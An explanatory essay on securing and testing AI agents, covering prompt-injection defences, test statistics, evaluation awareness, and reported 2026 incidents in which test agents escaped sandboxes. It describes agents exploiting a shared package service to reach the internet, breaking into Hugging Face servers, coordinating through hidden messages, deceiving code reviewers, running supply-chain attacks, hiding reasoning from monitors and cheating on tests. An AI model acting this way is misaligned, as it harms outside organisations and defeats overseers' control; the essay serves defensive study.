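If the labels are correct, the agent cannot directly carry out a data flow that the policy forbids, whatever the model outputs. Costa and colleagues prove a version of this called explicit secrecy. It means that if an agent takes the same sequence of steps on two computers that differ only in their secret data, an observer who can see only the public results cannot tell the computers apart.

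The guarantee assumes that the agent takes the same steps whatever the secret data contains, so it does not cover leaks through the choice of steps. If the agent fetches one public page when the mail contains a job offer and another when it does not, the owner of those pages learns whether there was an offer. Timing and other covert channels can also leak data. A stronger guarantee would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible once it might have read a secret.

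The answer may also be false. Text on a web page could make the quarantined model report a lower price, and CaMeL would save the wrong figure in `comparison.txt` without breaking any rule. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model produce an empty summary. A policy could require trusted content as well as trusted actions, but then the agent could not send or save a summary of any outside content.

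The policy itself may contain mistakes. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate that checked the destination of each tool call. The gate looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the fields in AgentDojo's mail tool were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The main test, which covered only banking tasks, did not expose this gap. Three of 576 attacks succeeded, and all three changed a password.

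A perfect test score does not guarantee security either. Tool Filter, a defence that has the model choose the tools it needs at the start and disables the rest, stopped all 576 attacks in that test, but the agent completed only 25 per cent of its tasks. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and a wider range of tasks, 20 attacks got past Tool Filter. It can fail because a model chooses the tools, and because a tool the task needs may be the one the attacker wants.

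### Rules in plain English

Most users could not write a policy for CaMeL or FIDES. IronCurtain, an open-source research prototype by the security researcher Niels Provos, lets them describe an agent's limits in plain English (Help Net Security, *IronCurtain*, February 2026). A user of the example agent might write that it may read mail and fetch pages from the supplier's website but must ask before sending a message.

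Provos, in *IronCurtain*, explains how the system turns this text, which he calls a constitution, into rules:

1. A language model classifies what each tool's inputs do, for example whether a file path is for reading, writing or deleting.
2. It translates the constitution into rules that allow an action or refer it to the user. IronCurtain refuses anything that no rule covers.
3. It replaces phrases such as "my contacts" with actual lists, which the user can edit.
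4. It writes test cases from the constitution, and the system adds some that people wrote by hand.
5. The system runs the tests on the rules. A model may repair failures in up to two rounds, and if the rules still fail, the system does not produce a policy.

After that, ordinary software applies the rules to every tool call. The agent's own code runs in an isolate, a compartment inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and has no direct access to files or the network. The isolate does not have its own kernel, although Kaspersky's *Why AI agents need an iron curtain* calls it an isolated virtual machine. Provos warns that a flaw in V8 could let the agent out. Agents that need a full command line, such as Claude Code, run in a container without a network connection. The same rules apply to their tool calls, and their requests to the language model go through a proxy that holds the real credentials.

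If the hidden instruction told the example agent to email the user's messages to an attacker, IronCurtain would stop and ask the user. But its documented rules check which tool the agent calls and with what inputs, not where the data came from. An agent allowed to fetch any page on a permitted site could therefore leak private text by putting it in a page address. CaMeL's labels would prevent this. Provos lists the lack of checks on outgoing content as a known gap.

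He also warns that the model may misread the constitution, and advises users to review the rules it produces. People who write in English because they cannot write formal rules may struggle to check them, which partly defeats the purpose. The tests catch many errors, but a model derives most of the tests from the same text and might misread it the same way both times. Kaspersky considers the accuracy of the translation unproven and adds that isolating every agent takes a lot of computing power.

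Chalasani, Christodorescu and Jha (2026) avoid the translation problem by having someone write the rules in a formal language. Their system, PCAS, also records which messages and tool results led to each action, so a rule can depend on where data came from, even after the data has passed through several agents.

IronCurtain asks the user to approve any action that its rules refer to them, and Provos expects people to approve out of habit if it asks too often. An optional second model can approve an action if the user has already explicitly asked for it. A request to "push my changes to origin", the shared copy of a project, is explicit enough, unlike "go ahead". The model receives the user's words and a cleaned-up description of the action, so injected text has little chance of reaching it.

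### Tasks lost and rules to write

These designs stop an agent from completing some tasks, and how many depends on the kind of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an assistant for mail and calendars would lose little, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks in which the agent has to see the data before it can choose its actions. Only 5 per cent of the office tasks required this, which supports the argument, but about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks did. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks the payment in these tasks because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues count most of these failures as intended.

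They attribute many of the other failures to the model, which confused variable names or read untrusted data it did not need. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1 and 41 per cent with GPT-4o. A better model can avoid failures of this kind, but it cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

CaMeL is also expensive to run, which made it impractical for *Agent-Sentry* (2026) to test it on every case in a new benchmark. Designers have to label the data from every tool and decide who may receive it. A company that builds one agent for a narrow job can do this once, but Willison points out that methods for developers do not help users who combine tools themselves.

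Popular agents do not always use even the basic separation. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues reported that all four agents they tested gave trusted and untrusted text to the same model, including IronClaw, whose developers had made security a main aim.

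## Testing agents before release, from the 1990s to 2026

Pirch and colleagues found their weaknesses by attacking finished agents, but a designer would rather find such flaws before release. In his 1998 thesis Wobbrock doubted that anyone could test an agent completely if it learned from experience. He imagined an agent that adapts once an hour by choosing between two alternatives. By the end of a day it could be in any of

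2²⁴ = 16,777,216

states. At one test a second, checking them all would take 194 days. Checking the states possible after two days would take about nine million years.

The figure is the number of possible histories, and different histories can leave an agent in the same state. If each adaptation only moves one setting up or down by a step, the order doesn't matter and the agent has 25 possible states after a day. Methods available at the time could also have handled sixteen million states. In 1990 Jerry Burch and colleagues described a model checker, a program that proves properties of a system by exploring all its states. It could handle more than 10²⁰ states by treating large groups of them together. Researchers later applied model checking to agents, and it was the most common technique in the 231 studies of agent verification that Bakar and Selamat reviewed in 2018. But a model checker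 needs an exact description of how the system moves from one state to the next. A programmer could write one for an agent that followed a few hundred rules, but nobody has managed it for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

Wobbrock's other argument has held up better. A mobile agent can visit any server on a changing network, so its designer cannot list the environments it will meet. The same is true of the example agent, which reads whatever people put in their emails and on their websites.

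He also saw that testers might have trouble interpreting a result. Testers who want to learn what an agent decides by itself cannot order it to make a decision, so they have to arrange its surroundings to prompt one. If the agent then does something unexpected, it may have made an error or had a good reason.

His practical advice was to let the agent propose actions without carrying them out, and to run it on a network of virtual machines. Proposals are safe, but a test that stops at them can cover only one step, because an agent that proposes to search a mailbox cannot choose its next step until it sees what the search found. The test environments of the past few years differ mainly in what supplies that result.

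### Imitated tools, injected attacks and virtual computers

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second language model to imitate the tools. A test runs as follows:

1. The tester describes a tool, such as a banking app, and gives the agent a task that involves some risk.
2. When the agent calls the tool, the second model writes a plausible result that fits the earlier ones. No banking app exists.
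3. In an adversarial mode, the second model also invents circumstances in which a careless agent would do harm.
4. Another model reads the record and judges whether the agent did anything dangerous, and how serious it was.

This makes tests quick to set up. Ruan and colleagues tried to reproduce seven severe failures from an imitated command line on a real one, and succeeded with six. Setting up the real versions took eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes for the imitated ones. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified would be failures in the real world. The rest came from unrealistic results or errors by the automatic judge, so ToolEmu is better at finding cases for a person to examine than at measuring how often an agent fails. The safest agent tested in 2023 failed in 23.9 per cent of the cases according to the automatic judge, but the researchers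 had chosen those cases to be risky, and the models are long out of date.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES, in 2024. Its 629 attacks pair every user task with every attacker's goal in the same simulated setting. The simulated office, for example, has 40 tasks and six goals, which makes 240 pairs. The attacker's text sits in something the agent reads during the task, such as an email. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo uses code rather than a language model as the judge because text that has fooled the agent might fool the model as well.

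Fixed code makes results repeatable, but the agent can do only what the programmers anticipated. OSWorld, published the same year by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, gives the agent a real operating system in a virtual machine. Each of the 369 tasks starts from a saved copy of the machine, which the tester can restore after every run, so an agent that wipes the disk does not spoil the next test. The agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the outcome, for instance by opening the spreadsheet the agent was supposed to edit. The best agent of spring 2024 completed 12 per cent of the tasks, compared with 72 per cent for people.

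OSWorld tested whether agents could complete tasks, but not whether they caused harm in the process. In 2025 Thomas Kuntz and colleagues built OS-Harm on top of it, adding 150 tasks. In 50 of them the user asks for something harmful, in 50 the agent encounters a prompt injection, and in 50 the agent may cause harm through its own mistakes.

A cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers let an agent attack, is the closest thing today to the network of virtual machines that Wobbrock wanted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs several. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no planted weaknesses. The testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity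 simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, completed none. The range had no internet connection, but a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the result applies to an attacker who is already inside the network.

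Test scores can mislead in other ways. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limit on an agent's computing budget changes how capable it appears, so a test with a low limit may understate what a patient attacker could do with the same model. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend gets credit for a skill it may not have.

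Testers can also attack a whole product. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two ordinary software flaws that looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Testing the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security review might well have dismissed them.

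### What a clean test record establishes

Testers can estimate how often an agent fails without testing every state. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs and hardly at all on the number of possible cases, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But the runs must be independent and typical of real use.

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

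(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the failure rate were any higher, a test this long would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The table applies the formula to an agent that will run 10,000 times a day once it is released.

| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
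| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below this bound, but 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with 100 failures a day.

Tests can reveal an ability, including a dangerous one, in far fewer runs than they need to show that a harmful action is rare. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs on Zero Energy put its success rate there above 76 per cent, by the same reasoning.

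Counting runs can also overstate the evidence. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each. If an agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. Real agents vary from run to run, so the correct bound lies somewhere between 1 and 26 per cent.

### Repeated attempts

Wobbrock argued that designers should protect against even improbable failures, because anything that can happen probably will if many people use an agent for long enough. Small chances add up, as they do with the filters that Willison distrusts. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

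The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that attacks always succeed against one user in a hundred, because of how that user's agent is configured, and never succeed against anyone else. A single attempt against a random user still has a 1 per cent chance of success, but making 100 attempts against the same user does not raise that chance. A tester who tries each case only once cannot distinguish this situation from one in which the attempts are independent.

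In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published a test in which it used AgentDojo to attack an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeating each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent for one attempt to 80 per cent for 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some attacks evidently kept failing when repeated while others succeeded after a few tries. An attacker who can send another email whenever one fails should expect a success rate closer to 80 per cent, so a report that gives only the rate for single attempts makes the agent look safer than it is.

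### Why attackers are not a random sample

The upper bound in the table also assumes that the test cases resemble a random sample of what the agent will encounter. A company can come close to this for ordinary mistakes by testing on requests like those its users make, but not for attacks, because an attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it.

Suppose that one web page in a million would make the example agent leak its user's mail. A tester who tries 300 random pages has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker who finds such a page can show it to every agent that visits a popular site, and all of those agents will leak their users' mail. The test result is accurate for random pages, but it doesn't predict how often the agent will fail under attack, because attackers choose their pages deliberately.

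The US institute's test also shows how much the choice of attack matters. The strongest attack that came with the benchmark succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the best attack the institute's own attackers developed against the same model.

In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues applied this approach to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. CaMeL stopped all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks. Treated as a sample, those results would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.5 per cent, but only for attacks not tailored to CaMeL. The argument from CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because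 it also covers attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the labels and policy are right.

The effort an attack takes may be more useful to know than the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. In a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent, but most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which an attacker can make in an afternoon.

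### AISI's test with live internet access

Some tests use the real internet, because agents often need to download tools and a test without a connection may not show what they would do with one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in July 2026, when the institute was comparing two cyber ranges. The institute ran seven models 122 times in all, inside virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and deliberately gave them internet access. The developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber requests, were off so that the institute could measure the models' full ability.

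The agents' task was to find a piece of protected data in the simulated network. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but included no rules for using the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive its reviewers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

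The agents left through a connection the testers had given them, as the example agent does when it leaks mail through a web request. None tried to break out of its virtual machine. In tests that Anthropic disclosed the same month, agents reached outside systems because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. But this average describes none of the models. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That gives the following rates:

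| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% (upper bound) |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. The five other models had only about nine runs each, which is too few to conclude that they are safer than Mythos 5.

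The set-up also contributed, because in some runs an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. The institute does not know how likely this is in other circumstances and reports no clear sign of it outside tests. The incident is good evidence that these models can act this way without being asked, but it is almost no use for estimating how often a customer's agent would do so on an ordinary task with the classifiers on.

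### Simulated trials of GPT-6 Astra

AISI next tested this behaviour in a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole situation, much as they simulated single tools in ToolEmu. The testers gave GPT-6 Astra a security exercise like those in the summer's incidents and again switched off its cyber classifiers. Every website, person and program it dealt with was simulated.

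The institute tested for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. GPT-6 Astra completed one against a target outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5, an earlier model, in none. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks less often, but still did so occasionally.

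GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the question. The 29.2 per cent partly reflects how the model interprets a vague answer, and a firm refusal might have produced a lower figure. But agents in ordinary use also get vague answers, or none if their users have turned off approval prompts.

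The percentages do not predict how often customers will see this behaviour, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block it and the testers built the scenarios around incidents in which models had already misbehaved. The comparison between models is more informative, since all three faced the same kind of simulation, and it suggests that the newer model was more inclined to attack, more able to finish an attack, or both. Building on past incidents let the institute look for a known failure without risk to real systems, but the institute acknowledged that nobody yet has a good way to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

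### Whether a program can detect a virtual machine

Simulated trials are most informative if the agent cannot tell them from real use. Wobbrock thought that a virtual machine guaranteed this, because an agent inside one could not see beyond it.

Tal Garfinkel and colleagues examined the question in 2007, in *Compatibility Is Not Transparency*. One of them was Keith Adams, who had measured VMware's monitor the year before. They pointed out that makers of virtual machines try to run existing software correctly, and that this is a much easier goal than leaving no trace. They grouped the traces under three headings:

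- The virtual machine may behave differently from a real one. For example, a program can look for the unusual devices that a particular monitor simulates.
- The monitor uses some of the processor's resources. A program can fill a small, fast store of recently used memory addresses and check whether some of its entries have disappeared.
- Some operations take longer because the monitor has to step in. It can falsify the machine's clock to hide this, but a program with a network connection can consult a clock somewhere else.

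A designer can remove any one of these traces with enough effort, but Garfinkel and colleagues considered removing them all impractical. Nothing since suggests they were wrong.

They also expected the question to matter less over time, because companies were moving their ordinary work onto virtual machines, and malicious software that refused to run on one would miss many of its targets. This has largely happened for agents. Many do their ordinary work in virtual machines or containers, so an agent that detects one learns little about whether it is being tested. If every test and half of all real tasks run in virtual machines, an agent that finds itself in one should only double its estimate of the odds that the task is a test. It can usually learn more from the content of the task than from the hardware.

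### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A language model can recognize a test from an improbable company name, an overly tidy problem, or a secret file left in plain view.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from April 2026, describes an experiment in which the institute put the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was. At first the sandbox had no outside network access except to the language model the agent ran on. The agent identified the institute from domain names in network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username. With one request it obtained a list of more than a thousand models, from which it reconstructed a history of the institute's research. It concluded from this evidence that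 it was in a test. The researchers closed gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding the same information by other means. Removing every detail may not help either, because an empty environment is also suspicious.

The researchers had asked OpenClaw to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would look around unprompted. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and the people did better on records of agents at work than on chats.

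A model may also mention that it is being tested without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of conversations when Anthropic tested it with an automated investigator in 2025. This is the minimum rate at which it recognised the test, since a model can recognise a test and not mention it.

Recognising a test can affect how a model behaves. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in 2025 while training models not to deceive their users. For OpenAI's o3, the training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, and more when the researchers removed those mentions. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

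Newer models have not made testing easier. Transformer, a publication about AI, called GPT-6 Astra remarkably aware of evaluation. It also reported OpenAI's finding that the model is much harder to monitor than its predecessors and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If so, counting how often a model mentions a test will become less and less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. A revision of the card six days after the model's release added that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

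### What good behaviour in a test can prove

A simple model shows how much evaluation awareness could matter. Let *r* be the failure rate when the agent believes that a task is real, and *d* the share of tests it recognises. Assume the worst case, in which it never fails in a test it recognises. The failure rate that testers observe is then

*t* = (1 − *d*)*r*, so *r* = *t*/(1 − *d*).

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate in tests, *t*, is at most about 1 per cent. If the agent recognises none of the tests, the same bound applies to *r*, its failure rate in real use. The bound on *r* rises to 5 per cent if the agent recognises 80 per cent of the tests, and to 20 per cent if it recognises 95 per cent. An agent that recognised 99 per cent of the tests would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300, even if it failed every time it believed a task was real.

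More runs would help if testers knew *d*, but they can only estimate it from what models say and how they behave. The worst case may also be far from the truth, since many models may behave similarly whether or not they recognise a test. An honest, careful agent and one that behaved well only under observation would both produce a good record, so testers cannot distinguish them by the record alone. Additional evidence can come from Schoen and colleagues' experiment on the models' reasoning, from tests built out of real tasks, or from monitoring after release.

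An agent may also misbehave because it believes that nothing is real, and that a simulated victim in a hacking exercise is therefore an acceptable target. Help Net Security reports that AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra trials, because the model might have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were artificial. The 29.2 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

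The agents in the July test were dealing with real people, but AISI could not establish when they understood this. The evidence it had examined by the time of its report was mixed. An agent that mistakes the live internet for part of an exercise can do real damage. AISI's new safeguards do not depend on what the agent believes about its situation. The institute now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access during a test, and it is adding network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

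## Isolation failures in 2026 and the designs that followed

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep theirs offline during similar tests, but in July 2026 both companies disclosed that agents had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents got past the controls that isolated them. In the cases Anthropic disclosed, the prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but nothing blocked the connection.

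### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. To see what the models could do, it left out many of the safeguards that protect its released products. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package service. Many sandboxes shared this service, which could reach the internet.

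According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. They used it to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work alone, and to reach the internet. They then looked for answers to their tasks on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's technical account reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

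Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were unsolved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had an answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had found it. A few read the messages and refused to take part.

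METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to examine more than 70,000 messages. The investigators don't believe that this agent deceived them, but they cannot rule it out.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought down the package service, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July,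 but agents were back on the internet the next day.

On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The repairs in early July left the underlying design in place, since the sandboxes still shared a service that could reach the internet.

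OpenAI had monitoring software, in which a model reads an agent's reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after adapting its review methods to the behaviour in this incident, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

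On 20 July OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every sandbox in the affected research system and at first blocked all outgoing connections from the sandboxes. It later removed the package service from that system, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI also paused other research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before restarting it.

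Under the new design, high-risk code must run in a virtual machine, with separate network controls at the sandbox and across the cluster. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing across the industry.

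### The open test environments at Anthropic's partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which agents broke into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the environments were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

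In four of the runs, the agent attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything.

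Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate at which agents misuse an open connection may be higher, because the total may include many runs in which the agent had none. Anthropic also missed some records in its first search. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another case as serious.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

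The prompt made the agents' mistake easier to make, because an agent that believed it had no internet access had a reason to treat every system it found as simulated. The prompt also did not name any systems as off limits. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, to verify the configuration before each evaluation, and to check that each task has a solution. Prompts should also tell the agent not to use the internet, which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier blocks attempts to escape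 or to use an unexpected connection, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic and OpenAI made overlapping changes, but the failures called for different repairs. Checking that the network was closed would have exposed the fault at Irregular. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed a check for direct internet access, because the way out was through a service the agents were allowed to use. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, makes the same distinction and argues that instructions cannot compensate for weak infrastructure. Risky Bulletin also reported a hacking incident involving Meta's AI in August.

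### Would better sandboxes have held?

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. Its author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for running coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in that view. He objects that OpenAI's network boundary depended on a single proxy, which is weaker than a limit enforced at a lower level. Jason Keirstead, an executive at another vendor, LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need access to such a service at all.

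Some of the evidence supports the use of isolation. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got out only through the package service. Later an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' programs in isolated containers. The agent controlled that customer's container, but Modal says its platform and the isolation between customers held.

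However, it is easy to call a sandbox badly built after it has failed. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and did not know about the flaws that caused the failure. The shared service was a questionable choice even apart from those flaws, but a designer who removes it still has to rely on other software that may contain unknown flaws.

A second view is that ordinary virtual machines are no longer enough. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an agent escaped from one in all three successive trials, even though the tester updated the host further each time. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface.

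The tester had asked the agent to escape, so the trials show what it could do, but not how often an agent would try unasked. The trials also used only one computer and a full QEMU virtual machine, not a microVM. MicroVMs are smaller, but they have vulnerabilities too, which OpenAI has been reporting in several projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

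Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks better security controls alone will not be enough. She told Axios that securing test environments without changing the models is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for gaps if they have the same motives. She wants companies, researchers and governments to agree on standards for training models that have no motive to cheat.

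Anthropic tested the link between cheating and escape by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software from its released products could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

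In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. These results support Cotra's argument that a model's motives matter, but not the idea that better motives could replace a sandbox. The newer models may also behave differently outside a simulation. The case for better sandboxes is stronger as an explanation of what went wrong in July than as a long-term plan, because designers would have to keep finding flaws before the agents do.

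### How a shared cause weakens several layers

OpenAI's technical account recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an agent has to defeat them all. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, such as a virtual machine, a network filter and a monitor, and each fails against 1 per cent of attacks. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is

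0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three at once. This happens in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attacks. The other failures, 0.009 for each layer, remain independent, so the total is approximately

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Each layer is as good as before when tested separately, but the whole sandbox is a thousand times more likely to fail. Over 1,000 independent attacks, the chance of at least one complete failure rises from 0.1 to 63 per cent.

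A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the result, but removing nine-tenths of the shared failures would reduce it to about one in 10,000. The percentages are invented, and the shared fraction would be hard to measure because complete failures are rare. Real attacks are also not independent when agents exchange discoveries, as they did in July, because one agent's success can help all the others.

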